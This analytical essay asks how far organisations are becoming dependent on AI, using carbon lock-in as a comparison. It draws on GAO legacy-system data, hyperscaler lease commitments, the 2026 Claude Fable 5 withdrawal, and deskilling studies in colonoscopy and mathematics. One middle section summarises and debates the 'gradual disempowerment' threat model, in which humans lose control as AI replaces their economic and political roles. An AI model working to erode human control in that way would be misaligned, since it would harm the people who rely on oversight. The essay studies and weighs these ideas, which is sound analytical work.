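Agencies have postponed closing dates too. The Defense Department announced in 2000 that it would retire its contract system in October 2002. It missed that date, never funded a 2015 plan to replace the system, and had no current plan when GAO reviewed it. In 2019 GAO named ten critical systems, including the health and dam systems in the table. By February 2025, agencies had replaced only three of them.

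These ages are not typical software lifetimes, because GAO asked agencies for the systems most in need of replacement and gave older ones a higher score. Even the full list of 69 systems, where half of those with a known age were at least 25 years old, omits software that was replaced quickly. GAO's review shows that software can last for decades while people replace the hardware beneath it, but not how often that happens.

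Software with AI built in could follow the same pattern. A benefits office might replace its servers every five years and its AI model more often, while keeping the same forms, databases and procedures for 40 years. But the software's lifetime could overstate how long the office depends on AI, because the office might remove the AI after ten years and keep the rest. A supplier could end the arrangement sooner by withdrawing the model. Replacing old software may also become cheaper. The Defense Department, for example, is testing tools that automatically translate its old code into a modern language.

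### Measuring the commitment in money

One possible measure of commitment to AI is the money companies owe under signed contracts, much of which they disclose. Under US accounting rules, a company adds a lease to its balance sheet only when the landlord hands over the building. A company that signs a lease in 2026 for a data centre it will receive in 2029 therefore reports the future rent in a footnote until then.

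Moody's counted $231 billion of these leases at five companies (Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle) for 2024 and $662 billion for 2025. A Reuters count in The Spokesman-Review had reached $1.09 trillion by August 2026, and *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) put the total at about $1.3 trillion in November. Meta's filing *Commitments and Contingencies* reported $183 billion in March, and the company's share rose to $356 billion in September. Fortune (2026) reports $42.6 billion for Alphabet in the third quarter of 2025, and that amount roughly tripled in a year.

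Companies have also signed contracts to buy chips, servers, energy and other companies' computing. The table shows both kinds of commitment as of 30 September 2026.

| Company | Leases not yet started | Purchase commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $130.5 billion | $802.1 billion in contracts with more than a year to run |
| Meta | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion that it cannot cancel |
| Amazon | $164.9 billion | $159.6 billion for property and equipment, plus $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software |

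The purchase figures cannot be added together, because Alphabet and Amazon count commitments differently and Microsoft publishes no total. When a contract's price or quantity can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum the contract allows and Amazon counts the minimum. Including open purchase orders and other commitments brings Alphabet's total to $924.4 billion, but Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel.

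Much of Meta's total is for computing from other companies, which may lease buildings and order chips to supply it. Adding Meta's commitments to theirs counts the same computing twice, just as adding emissions from coal reserves to emissions from power plants counts the same CO2 twice. The totals also include money that is not for AI, such as Amazon's leases for warehouses and aircraft.

Purchase commitments tend to be short. Amazon will pay nearly half of its $159.6 billion in purchase commitments for property and equipment by the end of 2027. If payments fall evenly within each year, the average dollar is due in about 1.8 years. Leases can last much longer, but it is harder to tell how long a company is committed. Moody's gives the example of a data-centre campus that Meta will begin renting in 2029. The first leases last four years and will cost about $12.3 billion in total, and Meta can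 renew them for up to 20 years.

Under accounting rules, a company counts a lease's renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a chance of more than 70%. Suppose a company has a four-year lease and a 60% chance of renewing it for another 16 years. Its accounts show four years of rent, although the lease would last 13.6 years on average.

Meta could leave its campus after four years, but it might have to pay the landlord because it has guaranteed the property's value. The guarantee starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If it has fallen to $24 billion when Meta leaves, and the campus is worth $15 billion, Meta would owe up to $9 billion, or about three years' rent. Meta has not recorded a liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. The total for signed leases can therefore leave out both the rent Meta would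 pay if it stayed and the amount it might owe if it left.

### Software life and recovery time

A second candidate is the remaining service life of software that relies on AI. A survey could begin as GAO's review did, by asking each organisation for the age, cost and planned retirement date of its systems. However, GAO's tables do not record whether a system uses AI, and a new survey would have to define what counts as depending on it. GAO found that agencies did not even agree on what makes software old. The Defense Department, for example, calls a system "legacy" only when it is due to retire within three years.

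The third candidate is the time an organisation would need to restore normal operation without AI. A hospital could measure this by switching off its AI scheduling system for a day and timing how long staff take to book the usual number of patients without it. This measure comes closest to measuring dependence, but it requires a test or a real failure. Replacement times for old software are a poor substitute. Projects to replace American air traffic control systems take more than 12 years on average once planned, but the old systems keep working in the meantime.

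Recovery times also cannot be added up like tonnes of CO2. If two hospitals each need ten days to recover, both could be back to normal after ten days. If they need the same outside technicians, the second might not recover until day 20.

### No budget for dependence

Committed emissions are useful partly because we can compare them with a carbon budget, which every tonne of CO2 uses up. Dependence on AI has no comparable budget. Nobody has agreed on how to measure it or how much would be too much, and another year of using AI does not deplete a fixed allowance.

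Financial commitments have a limit of a kind, because a company can promise more than it can pay. Moody's found that the $662 billion of leases that had not yet started equalled 113% of the five companies' debt, as Moody's measures it. This comparison helps lenders judge whether the companies can meet their obligations, but it doesn't show whether schools or hospitals could manage without AI.

A contract also obliges a company to pay for something, but not to use it. If demand for AI falls, a company with a 15-year lease may leave the building empty and still owe a great deal of rent. Conversely, a hospital that pays for AI month by month might owe almost nothing, yet be unable to schedule its operations if the service stopped.

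## Would organisations that depend on AI be able to stop using it?

A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations can stop only if it has another way to schedule them, such as older software or staff who still know how. *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Robbins and van Wynsberghe, 2022) applied the idea of carbon lock-in to AI and warned that society was taking on this kind of dependence without knowing its consequences. It argued that if schools, banks and governments come to rely on AI, society will also find it hard to give up the electricity, minerals and hardware that AI needs.

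They start from features of infrastructure that the sociologist Susan Leigh Star identified. Infrastructure sits inside other systems and builds on older ones, and people notice it only when it fails. AI fits this description, but the resemblance doesn't show how hard AI would be to remove. Their best example is the Facebook outage of 2021, which left many businesses in Ghana unable to function. Facebook uses AI to sort posts and target advertisements, but those businesses needed Facebook as a way to reach customers. A version that listed posts by date might have served them nearly as well.

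Robbins and van Wynsberghe acknowledge that nobody knows how sustainable AI is. They cite a 2019 estimate that training one large model could release 284 tonnes (626,000 pounds) of CO2. The average one-gigawatt coal plant described earlier releases that much in about 36 minutes. Dependence on AI also ties people to electricity more than to CO2, much as roads tie people to driving more than to petrol. Robbins and van Wynsberghe do not accept this as a defence of AI, because they think any large use of energy matters during a climate emergency.

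### Replacing people's work and judgement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose the influence that comes with them, and voting and consumer choice have less effect too.

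Some steps in the argument have historical support, and others are predictions.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The economy serves people because they do the work and buy the products | Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% |
| Governments respond to people they depend on | States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them |
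| AI will replace people in nearly all mental work | Prediction |
| Organisations that keep people in charge will lose to those that do not | Prediction from economic reasoning |
| Loss of influence in one area will spread to others | Past cases without AI, such as tobacco companies' influence on laws and culture |
| The loss will be worldwide and permanent | Prediction |

The fourth step matters most for an organisation that wants to stop using AI. If rivals work faster because they let AI make decisions, a company that returns to human judgement may lose its customers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that companies could face this pressure before AI can work alone, because people working with AI may outcompete people working without it.

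Critics have mostly attacked the last step. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says that AI systems in different countries are unlikely to act together against people, and that there will probably be many competing systems, with people owning much of the technology. The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and could tax whatever AI earned. It concludes that a few people might end up with most of the power, but that everyone would lose it only if AI systems failed to do what people wanted. It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

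In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and overlook how people's opposition could slow or reverse it. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI in its 2023 strike. But Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

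Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. The dispute is mainly about whether humanity as a whole would lose control. A single hospital or tax office could become unable to work without AI long before humanity lost control, or even if it never did.

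### Unruh's mechanisms and AI

Unruh attributed carbon lock-in to the way firms, lenders, professions and governments organised themselves around fossil fuels. The table rates the evidence from 2025 and 2026 that the same is happening with AI. "Observed" means the mechanism is already at work, and "partial" means only some of it is visible or its effect is unknown.

| Mechanism | Evidence | Whom it mainly ties to AI |
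|---|---|---|
| Learning and scale | Partial | Suppliers |
| Shared standards | Partial | Users |
| Finance | Observed | Suppliers, landlords and lenders |
| Trained professions | Mostly absent | Users |
| User habits | Partial | Users |
| Lobbying | Partial | Suppliers |
| Government support | Observed | Suppliers |

**Learning and scale.** AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* argues that the pursuit of ever larger systems kept a handful of technology companies in control of the market. In Arthur's model, a technology's sales improve only that technology, but AI companies seem to learn from one another as well. Marginal Revolution notes that people have cheaply copied the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Such copying weakens any one supplier's lead, but it makes AI as a whole cheaper and harder to give up.

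A shared standard can make it easier to change supplier but harder to change the system itself. A railway with standard-gauge track can buy trains from any maker, but it cannot easily change the gauge. If all AI models accepted the same kind of request, customers could change supplier more easily and would have less reason to keep a system that worked without AI. The industry has not settled on one design. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and others keep theirs on their own computers. Jedlička expects differences between American, European and Chinese rules to prevent full standardisation.

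The leases and purchase contracts described earlier total more than a trillion dollars. They give suppliers and their lenders a strong reason to keep customers, but they don't oblige a customer such as a hospital to stay.

Unruh described mechanics, highway engineers and car workers whose jobs depended on the car. Jedlička imagines that a similar group of "AI-loyalists" could emerge. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely, which is an early sign of professional training, but it teaches doctors to use a tool and does not create a profession that depends on AI. Some organised workers have so far fought AI, whereas the car workers' union had an interest in more driving.

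**User habits.** *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) varied what it cost participants to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, which shows that they respond to price, as car buyers did in Türkiye and New Zealand. Evidence of a habit would be people continuing to ask after the price rose.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies have an obvious reason to oppose rules that would reduce their profits. Jedlička says the largest firms can now influence lawmakers. Neither estimates how much lobbying has changed any law.

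**Government support.** The White House announced Stargate, a programme of very large data centres, with ten under way in Texas according to Tech Policy Press' *The Ugliest Thing San Francisco Ever Built*. China's government also spends heavily on AI research, partly for military purposes. Governments can support an industry while restricting one of its products. The US government once sued General Motors under competition law while extending the road network. In June 2026 it ordered restrictions that led Anthropic, one of the country's main AI companies, to withdraw its newest model.

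The evidence of lock-in is therefore stronger for the companies that supply AI than for their customers. The suppliers have borrowed, built and signed contracts on the assumption that demand will grow.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign nationals from other users, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *Grounded*, an article in an AI newsletter. By 9:59 pm, software that called Fable 5 received an error message directing it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models kept working.

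Fable 5 came back after 19 days with new restrictions. A filter blocked sensitive requests before they reached the model, and Anthropic warned that the filter might also stop some legitimate programming work. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a testing group, BridgeMind, reran its programming tests and saw the model's score for fixing bugs fall from 86.2 to 25.9. The group said many tasks were now going to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified BridgeMind's results. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, and from the next day they had to pay for each use (Mehta, 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*).

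Users complained about the price, the limits and the filter, but their complaints do not show how many customers moved to another company, let alone how many went back to working without AI. The episode is also a weak test of dependence because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, and those that had used Opus 4.8 the week before could go back to it.

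The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how quickly a supplier or government can remove a model. It became unavailable within five hours of the order, whereas a power plant's owner usually announces a closure years ahead and often postpones it. A business that relied on something only Fable 5 could do would have had no time to prepare.

A company that loses one model can usually switch to another from the same supplier. If the supplier fails or cuts the company off, it can go to a competitor, though it may have to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests. It can also download an open-weight model, which the developer cannot switch off remotely. In all these cases the company still depends on AI. Replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is like replacing one petrol car with another. To stop using AI altogether, the company would need people or ordinary software that could take over the work.

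### What people can do after the AI is gone

Several experiments have tested how well people work after losing AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to American adults recruited online. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

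The medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it and after the clinics removed it.

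| Test without AI | People | Never used AI, or before using it | After using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 adults | 74% solved | 57% solved |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 adults | 77% solved | 71% solved |
| Colonoscopy, Poland | 19 experienced doctors | Found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures | 22.4% |
| Colonoscopy, Norway | 6 experienced doctors | Found a growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% | 27.2% |
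| Colonoscopy, Norway | 7 less experienced doctors | Found a growth of 5 mm or more in 31.9% | 36.3% |

(An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer.)

The first fractions experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. They excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. If they had excluded only 3% of the group without AI, and the additional people kept in that group had failed all three final problems, its score would have been about 56% and the gap would have vanished.

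The second experiment fixed this by testing people before they had any help. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, but the remaining gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. Participants who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but they had scored about the same on the first test. Pay did not depend on performance, so participants had little reason to persist. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the study is weak evidence about what happens after years of use.

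Wu and colleagues also found that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, while those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Bastani and colleagues. High-school students who practised mathematics with AI did better during practice but worse in a later test than students who had practised without it. An AI tutor designed to guide students instead of simply answering removed most of the harm. In another experiment, by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of tools. Neither experiment shows that people permanently lost a skill they already had.

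*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants investigated the cause of a problem, some of them with AI, and then answered questions without it. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. But the questions were about the same problem, so participants could have remembered what the AI told them without getting better at solving new problems.

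The Norwegian trial was too small to show whether the two colonoscopy studies really disagree. Its results for experienced doctors are consistent with anything between a rise to about 31% and a fall to about 23%, and a fall of that size would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had less reason to rely on the software, since they found no more growths with it than without it. In Poland, other changes over the six months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall.

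Even if AI did cause the Polish result, the doctors still found adenomas at almost 80% of their earlier rate. A hospital could keep working at that level, although about six more patients in every hundred would leave with an undetected adenoma. This loss of quality is much less severe than being unable to work at all.

### Why many organisations could still stop

The clinics in the Norwegian trial were able to give up AI. After they removed the software, the 13 doctors performed another 1,521 colonoscopies. They could do this because the AI had only added a marker to the screen. A doctor still steered the camera, judged each growth and decided what to remove.

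Much use of AI may be easy to stop. An office that asks AI to tidy its letters and an office that lets AI decide benefit claims both count as users, but the first could stop tomorrow. A survey of how many organisations use AI therefore doesn't measure how many depend on it. A better survey would ask who did the work before, whether those people are still there, and when they last did it without AI.

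AI also needs regular updating. Robbins and van Wynsberghe cite reports that many AI systems stopped working properly during the Covid-19 pandemic because people's behaviour changed. Developers had to train new models. Each update costs money and gives the organisation a chance to ask whether the AI is worth keeping.

Competition also protects customers, because a supplier that raised its prices sharply would lose some of them to rivals or to open-weight models. But as with changes of model, an organisation that switches still depends on AI. Competition may even deepen that dependence, since managers who trust that they can always find another supplier have less reason to pay for human staff as a reserve.

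### How long it takes to rebuild a workforce

Staff are the part of this defence most likely to weaken. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms will stop training people for a task once they expect AI to take it over, even before it can, and that young people will avoid careers that seem likely to disappear. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

Suppose a benefits office has 40 people who can assess claims. AI takes over most of the work, so the office stops hiring, and four assessors leave each year. Training a new assessor takes two years, and each assessor can train one person at a time. The table shows how long the office would need to get back to 40 assessors if it gave up AI, assuming nobody left in the meantime.

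| Years after hiring stops | Assessors left | Years needed to get back to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | Nobody is left to teach |

The office would have replaced its servers about twice in those ten years, and it could buy new ones far faster than it could train assessors. While a coal plant becomes cheaper to close as it ages, the office would find AI harder to give up each year, and much harder towards the end of the decade.

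The same delay affects skilled professions. Pedersen and colleagues count a doctor as experienced after more than 1,000 colonoscopies. At 200 a year, that takes five years, about as long as an AI server lasts.

A real office would have some ways to manage without AI. It could hire assessors from elsewhere, unless other offices had stopped training them too. It could bring back people who had retired. AI might help to train new assessors, since the guided tutor in the mathematics experiment avoided most of the harm to learning. But all of these take time, and a supplier can withdraw a model in an afternoon.

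The argument that a gradual problem leaves time to respond also assumes that someone notices it. In the example, the office processes claims normally for all ten years, and its costs fall as people leave. Its managers would see the problem only if they counted their remaining assessors or the AI failed. This is what Robbins and van Wynsberghe mean when they say that people notice infrastructure when it breaks down.

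Keeping the ability to work without AI would be much easier than rebuilding it late. If the office replaced two of the four assessors who left each year, it would still have 20 after ten years. It could then return to full strength in two years, as long as those 20 had assessed enough claims themselves to teach the work.
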